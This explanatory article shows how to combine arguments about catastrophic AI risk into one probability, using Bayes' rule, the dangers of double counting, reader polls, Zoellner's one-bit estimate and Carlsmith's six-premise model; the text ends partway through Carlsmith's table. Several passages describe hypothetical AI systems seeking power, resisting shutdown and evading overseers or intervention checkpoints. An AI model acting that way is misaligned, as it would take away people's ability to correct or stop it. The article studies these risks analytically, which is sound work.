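# Combining arguments for and against catastrophic AI risk into one probability

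## What it means to add up arguments about AI catastrophe

Researchers, forecasters and people inside technology companies publish estimates of the probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. There are no past cases from which to calculate this probability, so the estimates rest on arguments about how capable AI systems will become, whether people will be able to control them, what a hostile system could physically do, and how governments would respond. Some of these arguments make catastrophe seem more likely, others make it seem less likely, and none is decisive on its own. Probability theory provides an exact method for combining them into one probability, but the method is hard to follow in practice, and the usual shortcut can change the answer by tens of percentage points.

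The arguments in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* are typical. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says that in the laboratory work, one piece out of place ruins the product. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be disprovable. If all three are right, a system could trick someone, the virus would probably fail, and the people who predict extinction still have to say what would prove them wrong. It is far from obvious how probable that makes a catastrophe.

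Adding arguments up makes sense only if they all bear on the same claim, and published estimates concern different claims. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no deadline. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction alone within the next decade at more than 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Loss of control over AI systems is also a separate event,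 since it might not kill anyone.

Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure has to give the AI Impacts question at least as high a probability, because extinction within ten years is one of the outcomes that question covers. But someone can consistently give 10% to the broader question and 1% to extinction within a decade. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from under 0.01% to 99.9% and notes that people use "doom" to mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.) So the estimates differ partly because people disagree about the world and partly because they are answering different questions.

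Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed not unreasonable. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Probability theory only determines what follows from judgements that someone has already made, so it does not remove this difficulty.

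### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write H for the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and E for some piece of evidence. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The prior is the credence someone holds before taking E into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A credence of 10% is odds of 1:9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

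posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not-H)

The vertical bar means "given". The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

If the prior is 10% and a piece of evidence is four times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the odds go from 1:9 to 4:9. The new probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 4/13, or about 31%. Only the ratio of the evidence's probabilities in the two worlds matters, so evidence with probabilities of 80% and 20% moves the credence exactly as far as evidence with probabilities of 8% and 2%.

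A claim can remain improbable even when there is strong evidence for it. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022), a patient has an eye feature that is ten times as common among people with Marfan syndrome as among everyone else. But only one person in 15,000 has the syndrome, so the probability that the patient has it is still below 0.1%. Similarly, people who agree on the strength of every argument about AI risk can still reach very different probabilities of catastrophe if they started with very different estimates.

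Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains the convention of measuring evidence in bits, where each bit is a factor of two in the odds. A 4:1 ratio is then two bits in favour, and 1:4 is two bits against. The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of this ratio the weight of evidence, and his *Weight of Evidence* states that initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. For example, a prior of 10% is about −3.2 bits, and two bits in favour bring it to −1.2. On this scale one can literally add up the arguments, but it is hard to decide which numbers to add.

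### Using everything one knows

Under the principle of total evidence, a credence should take account of everything one knows that bears on the claim. Otherwise, a person could get any answer they liked by choosing which evidence to count. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap named the principle and set it out in *On the application of inductive logic* (1947). *The principle of total evidence reprised*, by Taroni, Aitken and colleagues, describes a murder trial in Venice that shows what the principle forbids. The court gave the defendant a life sentence, relying on a single forensic item, a laboratory result that matched DNA on her necklace to the victim. It left out a fingermark in the victim's blood that did not fit her, shoe-marks that fitted none of her shoes, and a search that found no blood on her belongings.

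Most people find the principle obvious, but it is hard to say why it holds. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the puzzle in the early twentieth-century work of C. D. Broad and John Maynard Keynes, and explains it using the philosopher A. J. Ayer's later example of a bet on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given that fact and many others. If probability is a logical relation between evidence and a claim, as Carnap thought, both figures are correct, and logic alone gives no reason to base the bet on the second.

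Good answered in 1967 with a short proof about someone who chooses whatever action has the highest expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. If that person can make an observation at no cost before acting, the expected utility of looking first is never lower than that of acting at once, and it is higher whenever the result could change the choice. This is because looking first lets the person pick the best action for each possible result, instead of one action for all of them, and they can still pick the same action every time.

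For example, suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 10 units, and a precaution that prevents it costs 2 units. Without further information, the precaution is not worth buying, because the expected loss is 2 units with it and 1 unit without it. Now suppose there is a free test that comes back positive 80% of the time if the disaster is coming and 20% of the time if it is not. The precaution is worth buying after a positive result, which raises the chance of disaster to 31%, but not after a negative one, which lowers it to under 3%. Averaged over both results, the test reduces the expected loss from 1 unit to 0.72.

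But Ayer had asked about evidence one already has, while Good's proof concerns new observations. Good replied that existing evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting it is itself an observation. If consulting the record takes almost no effort, it is worth continuing until one has consulted all of it.

Philosophers still disagree about how widely the theorem applies. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls the conclusion false as usually stated and analyzes the proof's presuppositions. One is that making the observation does not change whether an available action would succeed. According to Wheeler, the received view among Bayesians is that learning has a hidden downside in every purported exception. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to evidence that is itself uncertain. The theorem's conditions seem easy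 to meet for someone reading published arguments about AI, since the reading takes an hour and barely changes the future. They are harder to meet for a laboratory that would have to build a dangerous system in order to test it.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Turing found that when the weight of evidence follows a bell curve, its spread is large compared with its mean (Good, 2003, *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*). By Turing's formula, evidence with an average strength of roughly 8:1 in favour of the truth will favour the wrong conclusion about one time in six.

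### Multiplying ratios, and when that is legitimate

The principle of total evidence tells a reader to use every argument. It leaves open how to combine them. For three pieces of evidence the exact rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of E1 × ratio of E2 given E1 × ratio of E3 given E1 and E2

Each piece gets its ratio in the light of the pieces before it. This is joint weighing. The shortcut drops the conditions:

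posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of E1 × ratio of E2 × ratio of E3

This second rule is tallying, which scores each argument alone and then adds the scores. The two rules agree when the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that if you already knew H was true, learning one piece would tell you nothing about the others, and the same would hold if you knew H was false. The pieces can still be related in the ordinary sense. Two honest witnesses tend to agree simply because both saw the same crime, and that agreement does not make the tally wrong.

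Arbital gives an example in which adding up the evidence works. Andrew or Betty, equally likely, will collect a visitor from the airport. A blue car is already waiting, and it honks. Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to take the blue car, which is one bit against Betty. She is four times as likely as Andrew to honk, which is two bits for her, and twice as likely to be early, which is one more. The total is two bits in her favor, or an 80% probability that Betty is the driver. The example stipulates that the three habits are unrelated. If Betty honked only when she arrived early, the bit for being early would already be counted in the honk and would have to be dropped.

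Arguments about AI often overlap. Suppose one argument for catastrophe is that developers train modern systems instead of designing them, so they cannot tell directly what goals the systems have. Another is that nobody can verify whether a trained system has the goals its developers intended. Someone hears the two arguments on different days and rates each at 4:1. If they started at 10%, their posterior depends on how much the second argument adds once they already know the first.

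| Relation of the second argument to the first | Its ratio, given the first | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates it | 1:1 | 4:9 | 31% |
| Overlaps by half (one bit of two is new) | 2:1 | 8:9 | 47% |
| Conditionally independent of it | 4:1 | 16:9 | 64% |
| Each makes the other more telling | 16:1 | 64:9 | 88% |

All four rows are compatible with the separate ratings of 4:1, so those ratings do not determine the joint answer. A person who tallies the arguments assumes the third row, usually without noticing.

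Good illustrates double counting with a defendant on trial. A juror might assume that the police had reasons for charging this person, and so raise the starting odds of guilt. But prosecutors will present those same reasons as evidence at the trial, so the juror would count them twice. Evidence that has already been counted has a likelihood ratio of exactly one, so it should not change the odds again. People can make the same mistake with expert surveys about AI. Someone who takes the researchers' median of 10% as a prior, and then updates on the arguments that led the researchers to that figure, has counted those arguments twice.

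Tallying can also miss what facts imply in combination. Alan Dershowitz, a law professor, had argued that courts should not admit evidence that a husband battered his wife, since batterers seldom go on to murder. Good pointed out that Dershowitz had overlooked the fact that somebody had murdered the wife. Battery alone makes murder only slightly more likely, and a murder alone does not identify the killer. Good used Dershowitz's own statistics to estimate odds of about 10 to 1 that a husband who battered his wife about once a year was guilty, given both facts and no other evidence.

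In a cleaner case, two people each have a four-digit code, and the claim is that one copied it from the other. The first code is 7392, and so is the second. Neither fact alone is evidence of copying. But if both people had chosen at random, the codes would match once in ten thousand times, so the two facts together favour copying by 10,000 to 1. That is more than thirteen bits of evidence, but a tally of the facts' separate weights gives zero. A milder version comes up whenever one argument about AI concerns ability and another concerns motive. A system's ability to evade its overseers and a reason to do so each matter little without the other.

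### Dividing the evidence and dividing the future

An evidence partition is a division of everything known about AI risk into separate headings. With joint weighing, the result is the same whether there are two headings or twenty. The exact rule multiplies the probability of E1 by the probability of E2 given E1, which gives the probability of both. Taking the pieces in the opposite order, splitting them further or merging them gives the same product. In the case of the restated argument, whichever version is counted first gets 4:1 and the other gets 1:1, so the total is 31% in either order.

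When people rate evidence in pieces, their ratings can add up to more than the whole is worth. Good's 1985 survey puts the smallest weight of evidence that a person can perceive at about a tenth of a power of ten, a ratio of roughly 5:4. Suppose several weak considerations are together worth 5:4. Rated as a whole, they raise a credence of 10% to 12%. If someone instead splits them into eight parts and gives each the smallest perceptible weight, the eight ratios of 5:4 multiply to about 6:1, and the credence rises to 40% without any new evidence. This is an extreme case, but each item in a long list of arguments on one side can introduce a smaller error of the same kind.

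Good recommends judging the odds on the whole body of evidence directly, then judging them again piece by piece and checking that the two results agree. It may also help to imagine the evidence arriving in a different order. If the answers differ, at least one judgement is wrong, though you can't tell from this check which one.

An outcome partition divides what may happen, whereas an evidence partition divides what someone knows. The parts may be successive stages, alternative routes or whole scenarios, and each gets a probability. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, for example, multiplies the probabilities of six premises. The rule behind such products appears among the axioms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*: the probability of A and B together is the probability of B times the probability of A given B. A stage probability can't exceed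 one, so each added stage lowers the product or leaves it unchanged, while a likelihood ratio may raise or lower the odds. The typical error in an outcome partition is instead to judge a later stage without really supposing that the earlier ones have happened.

Many arguments about AI bear on only one stage of a catastrophe, and treating them as if they bore equally on the whole can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose catastrophe requires that some AI system seeks power against human wishes (50%) and that it then succeeds (20%, given that it tries), which gives a probability of 10%. A new argument favours the first stage by 4:1 and has no bearing on the second. It raises the probability of the first stage from 50% to 80%, and of catastrophe from 10% to 16%, so it favours catastrophe by only about 1.7:1. Applying the 4:1 ratio directly to catastrophe would instead give 31%.

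A second argument favours success by 4:1 but doesn't affect the chance that any system tries. By itself, it would raise the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 25%, a ratio of 3:1. Multiplying the prior odds of catastrophe by the two arguments' ratios, 1.7 and 3, gives a posterior of 36%. If we work through the stages instead, we multiply an 80% chance that a system tries by a 50% chance that it succeeds, which gives 40%. The gap is small here, but it exists even though the arguments concern separate matters and neither repeats the other. It arises because "no catastrophe", the negation of H, covers both worlds where no system tries and worlds where one tries and fails, and the two arguments bear differently on each. Good notes that simply adding weights usually requires both the claim and its negation to be simple hypotheses, each of which fixes the probability of every result. With AI,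 the negation includes many very different futures, so we shouldn't expect exact conditional independence.

### Arguments that contain no new fact

So far we have treated an argument as a piece of evidence, like a fingerprint or a test result, but many arguments about AI contain no observations. One such argument is that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to resist shutdown, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Someone hearing this for the first time already knew the premises but had never put them together.

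Ordinary probability theory does not account for that experience. Under the axioms given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, anything a set of premises entails has probability 1 given those premises, and logically equivalent premises support a conclusion equally well. A reasoner whose credences obeyed these axioms would already have drawn every consequence of its knowledge, so it could learn from a new experiment but never from a proof or a philosophical essay.

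People, by contrast, need time and effort to think, so they can learn something from the existence of a good argument. Good called rationality that allows for this "rationality of type two". We can treat hearing the argument as evidence and ask how much more likely someone would be to produce one this good if its conclusion were true than if it were false. The answer depends partly on the argument and partly on how hard people have searched for one. Suppose clever advocates would find an equally persuasive argument 90% of the time if the conclusion were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5:1, however compelling the argument feels, and a credence of 10% rises only to 14%. If they would find one only 9% of the time when the conclusion was false, the ratio would be 10:1 and the credence would rise to 53%.

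Checking an argument gives a reader evidence beyond the fact that the argument exists. The reader might go through the steps and find no flaw, or learn that able critics have tried for years to refute it without success. Hearing the same argument from a second author adds little, especially if the second author has read the first.

Good's theorem does not guarantee that reading one more essay on AI risk will improve a person's decisions on average, even if the essay is free. Its proof assumes an agent whose credences already obey the probability axioms, and the credences of someone who learns from arguments don't. The effect of reading the essay depends on whether the reader allows for who wrote it and for the opposing essays that nobody wrote.

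## Rating ten arguments one by one, and discounting them all at once

Two pieces handle overlapping arguments in opposite ways. Katja Grace and Nathan Young (2024) listed ten arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, on the AI Impacts blog, and asked readers to rate each one. Logan Zoellner (2024), in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, on the online forum LessWrong, rejected some of the arguments for catastrophe and gave the rest a single small weight as a group.

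### The ten arguments and their overlaps

Each entry on Grace and Young's list begins with a summary, usually a short chain of numbered premises. Selected counterarguments follow, and most entries then list people who have discussed the argument favourably.

| Argument | Reasoning in brief | One counterargument on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | People build capable systems that pursue goals, and fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare | Competence may not beat every other form of power |
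| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through better cognition and coordination, so a superior AI "species" would dominate humans | Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not clearly dominate them |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People hand most decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better | People already own far superior software without losing power to it |
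| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices | AI may also speed up human participation |
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create futures that others would find catastrophic | The same is true of anything that empowers people |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up work on other dangerous technologies and widens access to them | Technologies that could cause extinction may not be feasible soon |
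| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand how trained systems work, so unwanted effects are more likely | The harm may be too small to threaten humanity |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies kinds of competition that leave everyone worse off | AI's effect on the world's many competitive situations is unclear |
| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, which raise the chance of large risks | Electricity production has large effects too, and nobody considers it an existential risk |
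| Expert opinion | Median experts and forecasters often put 0.4% to 5% on extinction or similar disempowerment | Most of these groups have no demonstrated forecasting skill |

Grace and Young warn in a footnote that the ten arguments often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence. Some follow the same causal path to the same disaster and differ only in the concepts they use. The arguments about non-aligned agents, a second species and inferiority, for example, all begin with AI systems more capable than people and end with those systems in control. Anyone who accepts one of these already believes AI could have very large effects, so the large-impacts argument adds almost nothing. Other arguments support each other. If developers do not understand how their systems work, they are more likely to get the systems' goals wrong, which is a premise of the argument about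 non-aligned agents.

The rebuttals overlap as well. In *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher answers the list entry by entry and finds that the inferiority argument largely repeats the second-species one. The researcher also gives nearly the same reply to the arguments about catastrophic tools, multi-agent dynamics and large impacts, which is that AI multiplies what people already do, as other technologies have. Counting the ten rebuttals as separate is therefore a mistake, as it is with the arguments.

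### What the polls measured

Readers could vote on whether they found each argument compelling, choosing from four answers. On LessWrong, where AI Impacts also posted the list, voters rated expert opinion the least compelling argument, which surprised one reader. Others replied that AI researchers know how to build systems, not how to forecast their effects, and that a small change of wording in earlier surveys had moved the researchers' predicted dates by 20 years. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in one of the surveys behind this argument because he thought many of its questions assumed the perspective of people worried about existential risk. If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the respondents' median estimate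 of the risk would be too high.

The votes are also ambiguous. A reader of the AI Impacts blog complained that the list did not separate "existential risk is possible" from "existential risk is likely". This reader had voted on the second claim and often answered no. Someone who gave catastrophe a 15% chance could have voted the same way as someone who gave it almost no chance.

Another reader wanted numbers, and suggested asking what probability of catastrophe each argument would justify for someone who had seen none of the others. This reader thought asking for likelihood ratios would be worse, because anyone who saw ten ratios in a row would be tempted to multiply them, which would be a mistake because the arguments are not conditionally independent.

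Asking the suggested question avoids the temptation, but the answers, like separate ratios, don't determine the joint probability. Suppose someone starts at 1%, and each of the ten arguments, heard alone, would double the odds and bring the probability to about 2%. If all ten restate the same argument, hearing them all brings the probability to only about 2%. If they are conditionally independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,024 and bring the probability to 91%.

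Grace and Young also tried the arguments on the American public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Respondents gave a probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again. Grace calls the work "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking, so small differences between the arguments mean little.

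In the main poll, 65% of respondents kept their original probability, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3%. If that means percentage points, the average went from 24% to a little over 25%. A person who made the same change would be giving the argument a likelihood ratio of about 1.07:1, or a tenth of a bit of evidence.

Whether people raised or lowered their probability depended on what else was on the page. In the first poll, the counterarguments appeared below each argument, and 21 people lowered their probability while 7 raised it. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which might cancel the effect or reverse it again. So these polls measure how people react to an exchange that stops at a particular point, rather than each argument's fixed strength.

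The main poll also included a control argument, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was among the three worst at raising people's probabilities, but people rated it the third most compelling. A commenter suggested that this was because it is a good argument that AI will contribute to music. People may have rated how well each argument supported its own claim, which would make the ratings useless for weighting arguments about catastrophe.

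The expert-opinion argument did worst at raising probabilities. It included experts' estimate of about 5% for extinction. Most people had started higher, so another reader guessed that they had moved down towards that number. That would be a reasonable response. The same 5% can be evidence for catastrophe to someone who starts at 1% and evidence against it to someone who starts at 24%, so no single likelihood ratio for expert opinion would work for every reader.

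### Zoellner's one bit

Zoellner puts his probability of doom at 2–20% and sorts the arguments for a higher number into two groups. The "bad" ones are long lists of claims, most without evidence. His main example is *A List of Lethalities*, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The "weak" ones amount to the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's) will be powerful, that powerful things are unpredictable, and that AGI could therefore doom everyone.

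He takes his prior from Manifold, a play-money prediction market where traders put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2100 at 13%. He ignores the bad arguments and counts all the weak ones together as one bit of evidence, because he thinks most of them rephrase the same point. He writes that this raises his estimate from 13% to 30%.

Zoellner's figure of 30% is an arithmetic error. A probability of 13% is odds of 13:87, and one bit of evidence doubles them to 26:87, which is a probability of 26/113, or 23%. He probably doubled the odds correctly and then read the result as a probability, since 26 divided by 87 is 0.30. Reaching 30% would take a likelihood ratio of about 2.9:1, or one and a half bits, so the error makes the weak arguments look stronger than he meant them to be.

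He handles the overlap better than the arithmetic. Most of the arguments he calls weak do share a core, and if they are restatements, he is right to weigh them jointly and give the whole group one weight, which avoids double counting. But he doesn't explain why that weight should be one bit. At two bits the answer would be 37%, and at half a bit it would be 17%.

It also matters whether the market price already includes the arguments. Zoellner seems to see this, since he says his result follows "even if" no trader has ever heard that AGI might be bad. It is hard to believe that people who bet on whether AI will wipe out humanity have never heard this. If they have heard the weak arguments and weighed them as he does, the price already includes the bit, and he should stay at 13%. In that case, the traders would have been at about 7% without the arguments.

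Several commenters doubted that the price was a good summary of expert opinion. Traders can collect only if humanity survives, so they have a reason to bet on survival whatever they believe. And since the question runs until 2100, they are betting on what other traders will think in a few years. Zoellner answered that nobody has real money at stake, so people probably answer honestly, and that surveys of experts give similar figures. One commenter replied that the agreement shows only that the market and the surveys are highly correlated. If the traders took their numbers from the surveys, the market adds no evidence beyond the surveys themselves.

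Zoellner asks that arguments for doom fit in a sentence or two and that every claim in them be self-evident or backed by evidence, but he does not ask the same of arguments for survival. A commenter who works on AI safety objected to this, thought the arguments on both sides were equally incomplete, and started from around 50%. The commenter compared the debate to people arguing, before anyone had invented the internal combustion engine, about whether humans could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour. They could have found decent arguments on both sides, but none would have settled much, because the answer depends on the engineering and the pilot.

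Zoellner replied that anyone who departs from the expert consensus should explain why. That is fair if the consensus already reflects the arguments on both sides, but then no one should adjust the consensus probability for either side's familiar arguments. If the consensus reflects neither side's arguments, the weak arguments for survival should get some weight too. Giving them one bit collectively would halve the odds from 26:87 to 13:87 and return Zoellner to 13%. His method raises the probability only because he updates on one side's weak arguments and not on the other's. The commenters who wanted 50% also went too far, since poor arguments on both sides leave a person at their prior, which need not be 50%.

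### Long arguments and long lists

When a commenter offered a longer argument, Zoellner dismissed it with a calculation. He wrote that even if each of its ten claims were 75% likely to be true, the probability of all ten being true would be 5%. The multiplication is about right for independent claims (the product is 5.6%), but it applies only if the conclusion needs every claim. The commenter replied that some of the claims were alternatives, so one could fail without undermining the others. Another participant suggested counting the premises the conclusion depends on, including unstated ones, which is a better test than length because a two-sentence argument can rest on ten assumptions.

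Another commenter multiplied probabilities to argue that the risk is high. This person claimed that there are dozens of independent ways for AI to cause a mass extinction event, and that if each has a 10% chance, at least one is more than 99% likely to happen. Two dozen independent routes would give 92%, and it takes 44 to pass 99%. But the routes are unlikely to be independent, because a reliable way to control advanced systems would block many of them at once. Zoellner replied that one could equally list dozens of ways for AI to prevent a mass extinction.

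He gives the same answer to any long list. Faced with a hundred arguments for doom, he says, the easiest thing is to ignore them and write a hundred for the opposite view, since people notice the arguments that support what they already think. How an author treats the unfavourable arguments matters far more than how long the list is. Suppose there are a hundred independent considerations about AI risk, each with a 60% chance of favouring catastrophe if catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if it is not. An author who wants ten favourable ones will almost certainly find them in both cases, so a ten-item list is almost no evidence. An author who goes through all hundred and reports that 60 are favourable gives evidence of more than 3,000:1 for catastrophe.

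AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the wiki page behind Grace and Young's post, is openly one-sided. Its counterarguments are objections to particular entries, not a separate case for survival. The wiki's page on *Existential risk from AI* also links to a list of sources that argue against the risk. The selection runs the other way in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, whose interviewer talked only to members of the effective altruism movement who doubted that AI could plausibly cause extinction or thought the movement overrated AI safety. The interviewer did not count how often each argument came up. Interviews like these are a good way to find out which doubts exist, but they can't show how common or how strong the doubts are among people who have thought about AI.

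Selection may also keep strong arguments off public forums. One commenter argued that some of the best arguments for doom explain how to build a dangerous system, and that people who know them should not post them in reply to a public request.

A long list is still worth examining, because one entry may be very hard to answer even if the number of entries is worthless as evidence. Reading a hundred doubtful claims takes time, and the case for consulting all available evidence applies only when doing so takes almost no effort. But a reader could check five entries at random and stop if all five are poor. Another of Zoellner's critics defended long lists by arguing that, with extinction at stake, people must not overlook even one plausible route. That is a good reason for someone designing safeguards to read the list, but it does not make any of the routes more probable.

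People seem to react to the number of arguments as well as their content. The Rotman School of Management describes an experiment in which people who cared little about the issue found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. People who cared more were also persuaded by nine strong arguments, but nine weak ones persuaded them less than three weak ones did. If people simply added up the arguments, an extra one in favour, however weak, would never lower the total. The drop can make sense if people are also judging the speaker, because someone with a strong argument would normally lead with it, so nine weak ones suggest that the speaker has nothing better.

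### When many weak arguments are enough

Jonah Sinick (2013), in *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument*, makes the best case for relying on many independent weak arguments, which Zoellner refuses to do. Sinick says such arguments can together justify high confidence even if none of them would alone, whereas people who rely on a single strong argument find that their view changes a lot as new evidence comes in. One of his examples is the claim that quantitative careers lead to higher earnings. He thinks each argument for it is weak, but that there are few arguments against it.

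The earlier example of ten doublings shows what he means by stability. Someone who starts at 1% and hears ten independent arguments of 2:1 ends at 91%. If one of the ten turns out to be worthless, they drop only to 84%. Someone who reached 91% through a single argument of 1,024:1 falls back to 1% if that argument fails.

Sinick's approach depends heavily on the arguments being independent. Readers of his post objected that weak arguments are easy to invent for whichever side one favours, and that people hear more of them for the side their friends are on. Sinick agreed that this was a weakness, though he thought it smaller than it first appears. The problem is less serious for a question like earnings, where the arguments can draw on separate sources such as salary data and employers' reports, than for AI catastrophe, where the arguments often come from a fairly small group of writers who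 read one another's work.

A shared source of error limits how strongly a set of arguments can support a conclusion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that worried researchers would produce ten persuasive arguments even if no catastrophe were coming, because they share some mistaken assumption. The probability of seeing those arguments is then at least 10% if no catastrophe is coming and at most 100% if one is, so together they can't favour catastrophe by more than 10:1. Someone who starts at 1% can reach only 9%, however many bits the separate ratings seem to add up to. More arguments from the same group don't raise that limit, though an argument from people who don't share the assumption might.

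Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended a related method in his 2014 essay *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking*. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model out of their best guesses and accepts whatever it implies, so a single bad guess can ruin the result. In cluster thinking, they consider the question from several perspectives and weigh the conclusions against one another. A perspective that may well be mistaken gets limited weight, however extreme its conclusion. Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking generally leads to better decisions, but he values sequence thinking for discussion, because other people can see each step and criticise it.

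Cluster thinking works more like taking an average than a sum, though it is easy to confuse with tallying. Suppose a person starts at 10%, and two perspectives each suggest 20%. If both perspectives draw on the same facts, the average, 20%, is right. If they draw on conditionally independent facts, each multiplies the starting odds by 2.25, and combining them gives 36%. For an expert survey and a market whose traders have read the survey, the average is probably closer to the truth. A laboratory test of a system's behaviour and a historical study of how governments respond to new dangers surely rest on some separate evidence, which averaging would underuse.

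So Sinick's advice works when the arguments have separate sources, when someone has searched equally hard on both sides, and when the total stays below the limit a shared error would impose. Grace and Young say that the ten arguments on their list don't have separate sources. But Zoellner's single bit may be too little, because the list contains more than one idea. A person could reject every argument about AI systems with goals of their own and still worry that a human group will use AI to build a biological weapon.

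### Judging the arguments against the risk

Philosophers have also assessed arguments against existential risk from AI one at a time. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) took three arguments that critics make in the media, rewrote each as premises and a conclusion, and tested the premises. They found that none gives a compelling reason to discount or deprioritise the risk.

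According to the Distraction Argument, talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from the harms that AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for this. Lawmakers were still dealing with present harms, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as recklessness and malice. Since there are other good reasons to guard against those failings, there is little need to spend much on AI takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the premise is trivially true if "frailty" covers every mistake anyone could make. They add that people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter.

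The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument holds that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in almost every domain. They could decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, deny it access to weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are unpromising because a superintelligence could anticipate and evade them. They are more hopeful that people could decide not to build one. But developers might not recognise a dangerous system in advance, and competition could push them to continue. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

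Counting these as three failed arguments against the risk would badly misstate what the paper means for the probability of catastrophe. The Distraction Argument and the Argument from Human Frailty are mainly about where to spend attention and money. Even if talk of extinction did distract from present harms, extinction would be no less likely. Only the checkpoints argument bears directly on the probability, and the paper's test of it is stricter than the question requires. As Swoboda and colleagues write it, the argument concludes that humans have the ability to prevent the threat. Their objections give good reason to doubt that people could rely on this ability, but someone can accept all of them and still think that each checkpoint offers some chance of stopping a disaster. The argument can therefore have a likelihood ratio other than 1:1 even if it fails as a proof.

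Testing the three separately also hides a conflict between two of them. The Argument from Human Frailty works best if people are often reckless, short-sighted or malicious, while the checkpoints argument needs them to notice danger in time and act together to stop it. Anyone who finds the first convincing has a reason to trust the second less, so a sceptic who wants to use both must explain how people careless enough to create the danger would manage to stop it.

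## Carlsmith's six premises and the forecasters who re-estimated them

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to existential catastrophe into six premises, considered in a fixed order. Each estimate assumes that the earlier stages have already gone badly, which makes it easier to judge whether careless people would still stop a disaster. Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the charitable grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave each premise a credence and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. In 2022 and 2023, forecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment estimated the same premises. Their answers give 0.2%, 1% or 2.4%, depending on how they are combined.

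### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, and it understands what it could gain from power over people. Since power helps with almost any objective, Carlsmith worries that systems with the wrong objectives would try to take power from humans and keep it.

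| Premise | In plain words | Credence, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People will have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
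| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
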